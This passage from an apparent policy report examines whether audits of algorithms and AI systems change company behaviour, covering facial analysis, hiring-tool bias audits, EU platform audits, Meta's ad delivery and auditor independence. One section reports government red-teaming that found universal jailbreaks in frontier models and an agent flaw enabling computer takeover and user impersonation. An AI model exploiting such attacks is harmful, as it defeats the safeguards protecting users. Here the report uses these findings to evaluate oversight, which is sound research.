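Amazon was also under pressure from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which in July 2018 used Amazon's software to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that the ACLU had accepted any match in which the software was at least 80% confident, whereas Amazon recommended 99% for law enforcement. The reply, partly reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018), is dated less than four weeks before the second test, so Amazon had little time to change its product. Matching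 faces is in any case a different task from labelling them by gender.

IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which is better evidence that the audit mattered. It is unclear which part of the audit led them to act. Each company received a private warning, then bad publicity, and could see that two competitors had received the same. An auditor who copied only one of these steps might get a weaker response.

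### A better score on one test

The companies may also have improved more on the benchmark than in general. They had not received the test photographs, but the paper described the set in enough detail for a company to rebuild it from public portraits and train on those faces or similar ones.

IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers its program gave with at least 99% confidence. Both figures can be correct, but a customer who used every answer would have seen an error rate closer to 17.0%.

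Progress on labelling gender also does not guarantee progress on recognising people. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested how well 189 face recognition algorithms from across the industry could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. False matches, which can lead police to stop innocent people, were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

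As one remedy, IBM built a more varied training dataset, Diversity in Faces, from Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to appear in a facial recognition dataset. In June 2020, during protests over racial justice in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market. Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to police, Amazon for at least a year. The audit had given campaigners figures to quote, but the companies pulled back this far only when political pressure was much wider.

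### What other audits have achieved

Gender Shades was an unusually successful audit. Birhane and colleagues found that the effects of academic audits were often unclear, partly because the researchers seldom asked for anything specific. Only 14% of the abstracts of academic audits of products, models and algorithms used the word "accountability", and many of these papers diagnosed a bias without going further.

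Audits of datasets sometimes had a more obvious result. The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection used to train image recognition, withdrew it after an audit. Microsoft discontinued a dataset of celebrities' faces after a Financial Times investigation. However, withdrawing a dataset does not delete copies others have downloaded or change the models they have already trained on it.

Journalists had the most impact of the groups that Birhane and colleagues examined. Their investigations helped to end the use of a liver transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients, and contributed to a settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using a special audience tool for housing advertisements. Campaigning lawyers also had an impact. The British non-profit Foxglove helped to reverse the use of a grading algorithm for school-leaving exams and to stop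 the Home Office using an algorithm to sort visa applications. In Idaho, the ACLU won a court order against welfare cuts that an algorithm had calculated for people with developmental disabilities.

Several of these auditors were backed by a court or a government department, or could threaten to go to one. Academics who publish papers usually have neither that backing nor a credible threat to seek it. The influence of consultants is harder to judge because their reports tend to be confidential. A consultant may have persuaded a client to fix a serious fault without anyone outside finding out.

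Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit's goals, design and publicity matter more than who carries it out or whether it comes before or after release. In particular, auditors achieve more when they name a target and say what they want it to do. That fits Gender Shades, which gave each company its own error rates for each group. But their review did not measure success rates. Outside academia, Birhane and colleagues looked at prominent organisations, which may be well known because their audits succeeded, and they counted even media coverage as an impact.

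### HireVue's press release

A company can also get publicity from an audit without any clear sign that the audit changed its product. HireVue sells software that assesses job candidates, including through video interviews. After critics said its algorithms were biased, it hired the auditing firm O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). In a January 2021 press release, HireVue quoted ORCAA's finding that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" (The Markup, *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*).

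ORCAA had looked at one hiring test for early-career candidates. It interviewed HireVue's staff and customers, job candidates and fairness experts, but did not examine the code or the data used to train the algorithms. Several news outlets accused HireVue of misrepresenting this work. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors AI systems for bias, told The Markup that turning the analysis into marketing material undermined the whole field.

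HireVue replied that it had published the report and that its press release had said the audit covered a specific case. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said HireVue had been open to a broader audit and had not restricted ORCAA's access. By her account, ORCAA asked to focus on a single use, and the two sides chose one that resembled most of HireVue's assessments. But Birhane and colleagues say HireVue defined the scope. ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, said she could not comment, so it is hard for an outsider to establish who did.

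HireVue did make one large change when it stopped analysing candidates' faces. But a privacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had already filed a complaint about the company with the US Federal Trade Commission. The audit may have contributed to the decision, but nobody can tell how much. HireVue deserves credit for publishing the report, because critics could then compare the evidence with the press release. An applicant who saw only the quotation would probably have thought that ORCAA had tested the algorithm that scored her.

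### Repairs to frontier models

Developers of the most capable models now let outsiders look for flaws while the product is still changing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, do much of this work under voluntary agreements. They often look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on many forbidden requests, so it is more useful to an attacker than one that works on a single request.

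Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes weaknesses that the two government bodies found in the filters protecting models such as Claude Opus 4, some before release and some after. Anthropic fixed several individually, but it restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak because it judged that a patch would have left similar attacks possible. Restructuring is a more substantial response than a patch, since it also addresses attacks the auditor has not tried yet.

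OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports similar work. From May 2025, AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, in the months before the release of ChatGPT Agent (a program that carries out computer tasks for the user) and GPT-5. AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI repaired software, changed how it enforced its rules and retrained some of its filters. OpenAI says AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end.

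CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but tested the security of the released version, so any fixes came after launch. It found two flaws that, combined with another kind of attack, could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

The companies wrote both accounts and published them on the same day in September 2025. The AI Security Institute welcomed them and referred readers to them for details. This is some confirmation that the work took place as described, though the institute did not publish its own list of findings and repairs.

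### Two launches in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI was more open about repairs that its testers had not confirmed. It reported in the GPT-5.5 system card, which describes how it tested the model, that AISI found a universal jailbreak for harmful hacking requests in six hours of expert work. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked because OpenAI had incorrectly set up the version it gave AISI.

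For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave four private organisations more than a month to attack the safeguards, beginning on 3 June 2026. It says it dealt with all their findings before launch. AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for hacking each time, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI released the model with that warning in its system card.

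OpenAI responded to these findings but did not wait to launch until AISI could no longer break the safeguards. Its account of the testing mentions repairs but no delay to the launch. Outsiders could easily miss a delay, though, because a company that keeps its planned release dates private can change them without telling anyone.

Whether OpenAI was right to go ahead depends partly on how much the remaining jailbreaks would help a real attacker. AISI had advantages that an attacker would lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and immediate feedback on which attempts the filters had caught, so an attacker would probably have needed longer than a few hours. But an attacker needs only one method that works, and a developer that blocks each reported method separately may never block them all.

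The GPT-5.6 tests also show that outsiders can find flaws that a well-funded company misses. Before launch, OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. After further repairs, the best attack from that search no longer worked at all on the company's hacking tests, but AISI's experts still found other jailbreaks.

Safeguards seem to be improving overall. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for some kinds of malicious request. Outside testing probably contributed, but developers were also improving their safeguards for their own reasons. The institute has still found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

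### The audits nobody sees

Apart from the uninvited audits by researchers, journalists and campaigners, most of these examples come from companies that chose to be audited and then chose what to publish. A company that intends to fix its faults has less reason to avoid an audit, and companies have more reason to publicise a fix than a refusal to make one. The public record therefore probably overstates how effective invited audits are on average.

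An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose an auditor would find a serious fault at each of 100 developers, and 50 of them would fix it. Of those 50, 40 let an auditor in, but only 10 of the other 50 do. Later, 30 of the 40 repairs become public, but only 1 of the 10 failures to repair does. The repair rate is then 97% among published cases (30 of 31) and 80% among all audited developers (40 of 50). It would be 50% if auditors could examine all 100 developers and each still responded in the same way.

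Auditors describe both kinds of selection. O'Neil told The Markup that lawyers advise companies against hiring her, because a company that learns of a problem it can't fix can no longer claim it didn't know. She said this was the most common reason she lost work. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded another auditing firm, said she had turned down clients that insisted on reviewing her audits before publication. Confidentiality agreements cover almost all commercial audit reports.

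Frontier developers have similar freedom. When METR assessed four companies' internal models in early 2026, for instance, any of the companies could have withdrawn without the public finding out. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. The decision reportedly caused concern within the British government and at AISI.

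Anthropic's refusal to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release does not show that it has a policy of refusing. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that Anthropic had given AISI a preview version of Mythos in April, and that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But AISI could not insist on testing the new model, because Britain had not made such testing compulsory by August. A witness had told Parliament in July that legislation might eventually follow, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Any flaws that AISI would have found in Mythos 5.1 before release are missing from every list of faults, whether or not Anthropic would have fixed them.

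The bias can also work against the companies. Some repair a fault quietly, or before the auditor arrives, and get no credit for it. Journalists and academics who test products uninvited tend to pick those they already suspect, and a bad result is easier to publish. Gender Shades is less vulnerable to selection by companies, because the researchers chose which companies to test and reported the results themselves. But it is only one case, and it became famous partly because the companies responded.

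Developers could make their record easier to judge by announcing each outside test when it begins, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. They could later publish how many problems the tester found, how many they fixed and how many of those fixes the tester confirmed. OpenAI partly did this when it disclosed that AISI had been unable to check the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. This was more useful to readers than another statement that it had fixed everything.

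## Do audits required by law change behaviour?

Laws that require audits have changed some companies' behaviour, but the clearest change came where a company also had to meet a numerical target. Meta changed how it delivers housing advertisements after agreeing to such a target with the US Justice Department. New York City requires employers to audit their automated hiring tools but sets no standard for the results, and researchers have found few published audits. The EU requires very large online platforms to be audited every year. The platforms' audit results improved slightly in the second year, though auditors often avoided the hardest questions.

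### New York: an audit with no pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by race and sex. The employer must publish a summary of the results, including the impact ratios, and tell applicants about the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish results that show large differences and keep using the tool.

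The law was supposed to work through publicity. Applicants could avoid employers whose tools looked biased, which would give vendors a reason to improve the tools. This can work only if employers publish their audits where applicants can find them.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

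Wright and colleagues do not conclude that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two employers buy the CV-screening tool from the earlier examples. One interviews whoever scores highest, so it needs an audit. The other has its recruiters give the score the same weight as a cover letter, so it does not need one. An outsider cannot check how the recruiters use the tool.

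An employer that has published nothing may therefore not use a tool the law covers, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided not to publish a bad audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Researchers can count only the employers that comply.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, while an industry survey had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. People applying to large companies could therefore rarely have used the law as lawmakers intended. The difference does not show how many companies broke the law, because much of the software may fall outside it.

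### What the published audits could show

Most of the published figures looked good. In Wright and colleagues' collection, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Employers with worse results may simply have stayed silent. Gerchick and colleagues, with more audits to examine, found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each audit reports many ratios, for every race, sex and combination of the two. If 4% of ratios were low and an audit contained 20 independent ones, the chance of at least one low ratio would be

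1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 56%.

Missing data made even the good figures doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question. The group's true selection rate then lies between two limits:

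selected / (known + missing) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + missing) / (known + missing).

Suppose a tool selects 45% of white applicants and 400 of the 1,000 applicants known to be Black. The published impact ratio would be 0.89. If another 200 applicants did not give their race, the true ratio could be from 0.74 to 1.11.

By this method, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%.

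Some audits could hardly have found bias. Auditors may use test data when an employer has too few real records, and one auditor made up applicants' scores with a random-number generator. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted reports on HireVue's tools that probably drew on the same analyses.

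Comparing reports from different years comes closest to testing whether the tools improved. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023, but only 13 had a follow-up in 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year for a tool still in use. They could not tell whether the tools covered by those 13 reports had changed, partly because the reports lacked version numbers. Some of the 2024 reports also appeared to use data from the same period as their 2023 counterparts.

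Groves and colleagues (2024) studied firms that conduct these audits. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary, the firms had trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the loosely written rules would let bad actors pick favourable results. Groves and colleagues also examined public comments on the draft rules and found that industry lobbying had influenced the definition of a covered tool and the decision to leave out disability, age and pregnancy.

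### Waiting for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. Its commissioner at the time told the City Council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the job and had not received many complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She promised an "education-first approach".

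A lack of complaints is not reassuring when people cannot easily complain. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, tested the complaint process and published the results in December 2025. Three-quarters of the test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even with a working helpline, many applicants would not know that a tool had scored them.

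The Comptroller's staff also repeated a review in which the department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. They found at least 17 possible violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had published the results, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts audits under the law, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.)

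The department had taken the 32 names from researchers' lists of companies with published audits, so its review could not have caught an employer that had not published one. Even among these companies, which had at least tried to comply, it missed most of the possible violations.

The employers that published no audit also had little reason to change. A single violation could in theory cost more than $500,000 over a year, but only if someone noticed it. Publishing an unfavourable audit might help rejected applicants sue for discrimination. An employer that expected no inspection could reasonably decide that it was safer not to publish.

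The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better complaint handling and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found. The Comptroller concluded that the department had the power to look for violations on its own initiative but rarely used it, whereas Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave it no such power.

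Enforcement may be changing under Samuel Levine, who became commissioner around the start of 2026. His May testimony, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), reported that the department was authorised to employ 561 people, the most in its history, but had only 409 in post. The recent cases he listed included ones against delivery apps, fast-food franchises and a used-car dealer, but none alleging a breach of Local Law 144. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that by October Levine had set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list the automated hiring tools they use before the department contacts them.

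Employers have more reason to comply than they had a year ago. Finding out whether they are complying would require a new count of published audits.

### Europe's platforms: what the opinions mean

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must deal with reports of illegal content, disclose who pays for advertisements, and assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to public health or elections. Many of these risks come from recommender systems, the algorithms that decide which posts or videos each user sees.

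Each company must hire an independent auditor every year to check all of these duties. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that the auditor must reach "a reasonable level of assurance", which is the higher of the two usual levels in financial auditing. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is positive, the auditor must recommend improvements and the company must publish a response. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act, but an unfavourable opinion does not lead to a fine by itself.

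Of the 19 reports from the first round in 2024, only Wikipedia's contained no negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In the second round, a year later, 19 of 21 platforms received a negative opinion overall. Stripchat received a positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments.

KPMG (2026) gives a much more cheerful picture. From the first round to the second, positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. These percentages evidently refer to opinions on individual duties, and a single failure is enough to make the overall opinion negative. Suppose a platform has 50 duties, with a 6% chance of failing each one independently. The chance of a negative overall opinion is

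1 − 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 95%.

With an 11% chance of failing each duty, the chance of a negative overall result would be 99.7%. A company could therefore correct nearly half of its failures without much chance of a better overall result. To see whether a platform has improved, readers have to compare the opinions on each duty.

Some of the drop from 11% to 6% probably reflects real repairs, but there are other possible reasons for it. The second round included platforms that had not been audited before. An auditor who withholds an opinion on a duty also removes a possible failure from the count. KPMG audited TikTok in the first round, so it has some interest in showing that these audits work.

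### What the auditors left out

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025), a legal analysis of the first round, uses Facebook's audit as a main example. For its criteria, the auditing firm EY mostly copied the text of each legal duty and added Meta's own definitions where Meta had them. Under the contract, EY would not interpret the law. For instance, the Act requires a platform to handle users' complaints in a "timely" manner, which Facebook takes to mean within 72 hours. EY could check whether Facebook met its own deadline but did not say whether the deadline was short enough.

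These definitions were still worth publishing because they showed outsiders that Facebook treats someone as a frequent offender after seven infringements in a year, and then blocks them for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient, and critics can now argue for a stricter rule.

The auditors did little hands-on testing. The Act requires platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling the user. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's and Instagram's setting for this did not stay on, but EY's reports didn't mention the problem. EY, KPMG and Deloitte stated that they gave no assurance about the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms. Someone who read only the overall conclusions could easily think the auditors had examined whether the feed was harmful.

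Most of the opinions on systemic risks were favourable. Albert, who reviewed all 19 first-round reports for *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), found that auditors mainly checked whether companies had a documented process. For AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, the auditors gave no opinion on the main risk duties because the Commission was already investigating them. An industry group that includes the large auditing firms had recommended this, arguing that the Commission might have evidence the auditors hadn't seen. Albert thinks the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel finds nothing in the Act that allows auditors to leave out duties for this reason.

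This makes it hard to compare the audits with what the Commission later found. In June 2025, the Commission provisionally found that AliExpress had not properly assessed and reduced the risk of illegal products, a subject on which its auditor had given no opinion. In October 2025, it provisionally found fault with how Facebook and Instagram let users report illegal content and appeal against decisions. EY had skipped parts of the rules on both. The Commission also provisionally found fault with the access that Meta and TikTok gave to researchers, and both companies' auditors had skipped the rule on that access. The companies could still contest these findings.

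### X changes its auditor

The consulting firm FTI audited X, formerly Twitter, in the first round and gave opinions even on duties that the Commission was investigating. It was the only auditor to find a company in breach of the systemic risk duties. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system and advertising affected those risks. X also told FTI that it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but never produced that assessment.

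X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, saying the law was unclear and the Commission might reach a different view. For the second round of audits it hired another firm, BDO, which gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. Some of the negative opinions in the first audit were therefore missing from the second, although nothing in the audits showed that X had fixed the problems.

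Changing auditors is legal, and some EU rules for other kinds of audit require it periodically. But of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors, so X's decision looks less routine.

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. It was then still investigating X's handling of systemic risks, two years after opening the case, so X had faced no penalty for the failures that FTI described. If the Commission had required X to act on the audit or explain itself in detail, X would have gained much less by replacing its auditor.

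### Meta's target for housing advertisements

Advertisers on Facebook choose who may see an advertisement, and Meta's software then selects which of those people are shown it. In 2019, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues showed that this selection could skew the audience by race and sex even when the advertiser had not asked for it. For example, a landlord could advertise a flat to everyone in a city, and the software might show the advertisement mostly to white people.

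The Justice Department sued Meta over housing advertisements in June 2022 and settled the case at the same time. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act and a trivial sum for the company. It also agreed to build a new system to make the audience that saw an advertisement more closely match the audience eligible to see it. If the department was not satisfied with the system, it could end the settlement and take Meta to court.

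In January 2023, the two sides agreed on targets for the end of that year. The difference between the eligible and actual audiences had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of the housing advertisements covered when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. If women are half of the eligible audience, for example, an advertisement is within the limit if they account for 58% of the views, a difference of 8 percentage points, but not if they account for 62%.

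Meta's solution, the Variance Reduction System, regularly estimates who has seen an advertisement, then adjusts Meta's bids in the automated auctions that decide which advertisement a user sees. If too few women have seen an advertisement for a flat, the system bids more to show it to women. Meta does not ask users their race, so it estimates this from surnames and postcodes. An outside firm, Guidehouse, checked the results against the targets and reported that Meta had met them. The settlement provided for court oversight until June 2026.

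In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Basileal Imana and other independent researchers tested the system by buying advertisements as ordinary customers. They found that it reduced the differences between audiences but raised the cost of reaching each person.

They also found weaknesses in the target. Suppose men see the advertisement for the flat 6,500 times and women see it 3,500 times, although equal numbers of each are eligible. Meta could close the gap by showing it to 3,000 more women, showing it 3,000 more times to the same women, or showing it 3,000 fewer times to men. All three would meet the target, but only the first would tell more women about the flat. Meta could also have met the target by adjusting only small advertisers' campaigns. Imana and colleagues designed an alternative that reached more people from every group at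 a lower cost, so the extra expense was avoidable.

The settlement changed the product in a way that outsiders could measure. Neither Guidehouse's checks nor the researchers' experiments were designed to test whether the settlement helped people find homes, which is harder to determine.

### How much can three cases show?

| | New York City | EU platforms | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | None | Compliance with legal duties, many of them vague | A fixed share of advertisements within a 10% limit |
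| Enforcement | A city department, mostly after complaints | The Commission, after its own investigation | The Justice Department, with a court behind it |
| Penalty for a bad result | None under this law | None for the audit itself; fines for proven breaches | Possible return to court |
| Outside testing | Researchers could study the reports but seldom the tools | Little in the audits themselves | Researchers tested the system by buying advertisements |
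| Measured change | Few published audits; no evidence of fairer tools | Fewer negative opinions, for uncertain reasons | Smaller differences between audiences |

The results in this table may well mean that audits work when they have a pass mark and a strong enforcer, but Meta differed from the others in too many ways for its case to prove it. The Justice Department was dealing with one company, which it had already taken to court, over a quantity that the company could measure and control. The settlement also ordered Meta to build the new system, and the outside reviewer only confirmed that it worked as agreed. Meta might have made the same change without a reviewer, though the department would then have had to rely on Meta's own account of the results.

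The three cases show that requiring an audit is not enough by itself to change behaviour. An employer in New York can comply fully without making its tool any fairer, and X could reject its auditor's advice and hire another auditor. A legal duty is also not always necessary, since Microsoft and IBM improved their facial analysis software after an audit that no law required. Illinois's new law on frontier models resembles the DSA more than the Meta settlement, because developers will largely set the standards their auditors apply.

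The weaknesses in Meta's target also suggest that regulators who set a minimum impact ratio for hiring tools should check other results too, such as whether the tools still pick people who can do the job.

New York could soon provide better evidence about enforcement, because the department is gaining staff while the law's requirements remain the same. If researchers checked the same 391 employers again and found audits from 150 of them, the most likely explanation would be stricter enforcement. They would still need to test the tools to find out whether applicants were better off.

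## What keeps auditors and certifiers honest?

Auditors report more accurately when the companies they examine cannot choose or pay them, and when someone else repeats part of their work. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment on factory pollution in India. AI developers usually choose and pay their own auditors and certifiers, and most remedies proposed for AI would leave this unchanged.

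### The auditee is also the customer

An auditor who reports a serious fault may lose the client. X hired another firm after its first auditor criticised it, which broke no rule. This matters even if the new firm isn't corrupt, because companies can look for an auditor who takes a narrow view of the job, and other auditors can see who gets hired.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) collects evidence on this conflict from other industries. Owners whose cars fail an emissions test tend to go elsewhere next time, and testing stations that also sell other services are more likely to pass cars that don't meet the standard. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. Financial auditors did worse work for clients who seemed willing to buy other services from them later. The best-known example is Arthur Andersen, which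 did not want to lose the audit and consulting fees it earned from Enron, an energy company that overstated its profits by $1.5 billion.

Examiners can depend on developers for access as well as money. Government bodies such as the AI Security Institute don't rely on developers' fees, but without a legal right to test models, they need developers' permission. An institute that embarrasses a company may find it harder to test that company's next model.

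### An experiment with 473 factories

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for filing a false report.

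But the plants chose the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, well below the cost of taking the measurements properly, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants for it and left the rest under the usual rules for two years.

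| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineers from independent colleges remeasured a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |

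Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, and they put most of those readings just below it. When the researchers had the same plants remeasured, 59% of the readings were over the limit.

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting better auditors. Duflo and colleagues introduced the parts of the reform as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They think the parts depend on one another, because a higher fee without checks, for example, would let an auditor keep the extra money and still invent the readings. The bonus probably had its own effect, because the pollution that auditors reported jumped when it began.

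The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or by about 0.11 to 0.14 if the researchers capped a few extreme readings. For one common measure of water pollution, a fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Many plants were so far over the limit that they could cut pollution by this much and still break the law, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose.

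Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over. Accurate audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where plants had reason to fear the regulator. New York's hiring law lacks a regulator that employers have reason to fear, so more truthful bias audits alone might do little there.

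Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that auditors and the people checking them might start to collude over time. The evidence persuaded Gujarat's regulator to require random assignment in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a page from J-PAL, the economists' own research network. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new rules also require checks on auditors' work.

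### Who applies for a certificate?

Another problem with voluntary certificates is that companies decide whether to apply. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a lenient certifier with weak applicants can issue certificates that are worse than no information, and this has happened in practice.

TRUSTe sold a privacy seal to websites, including those of Microsoft and eBay. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) used results from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically tested sites for spam, spyware and scams, to compare popular websites with and without the seal. By that service's results, 50 of the 924 sites with the seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the 528,457 sites without it. The gap remained when Edelman allowed for the sites' popularity and type, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or email sign-up forms.

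TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants told it. In ten years it had revoked two certificates. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and none had led it to require a member to change its practices. Its earliest members were reputable, which probably gave the seal its good reputation. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 later failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006.

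TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of these findings. It said that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a site can improve and still be worse than average. TRUSTe could more fairly object that he tested sites for things its rules did not cover. For example, one certified site's sign-up form brought in 485 emails a week, but TRUSTe did not limit how many emails a site could send. Even so, users who took the seal as a sign of general good conduct were misled. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

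The certifier TRUSTe promised to recheck its members every year, but the FTC (2015) alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing, and said it had carried out most of its reviews.

A stricter rival had better results but stayed small. BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, examined applicants in more detail, and only 3 of its 287 certified sites failed Edelman's test. With so few sites, the low failure rate could be luck. BBBOnLine built up a backlog of applicants and later closed its privacy scheme to new ones, apparently because too few sites had joined, and its strictness may have driven some away.

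### Do certified companies improve?

ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, is the closest precedent for ISO/IEC 42001. Both cover a company's procedures and set no target for results. *Does Eco-Certification Boost Regulatory Compliance in Developing Countries?* (Blackman, 2011) used records of more than 80,000 Mexican facilities, including 298 private plants certified under ISO 14001. It compared these plants with uncertified ones that had been about equally likely to seek a certificate, judging by their past fines and other characteristics. Plants that regulators had recently fined were more likely to get certified. Afterwards, regulators fined them just as often as the similar uncertified plants.

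Fines don't capture improvements too small to affect whether a plant breaks the law. The studies from richer countries that Blackman reviews have mixed results. Certified American plants cut their air pollution by more than uncertified ones, but certification of Canadian paper mills was associated with increases in some kinds of water pollution. In another American study, plants reduced toxic emissions after adopting an environmental management system, but certifying the system made no further difference. If AI companies respond as those plants did, the benefit of ISO/IEC 42001 will come from its procedures, and a company could get most of it without paying a certifier.

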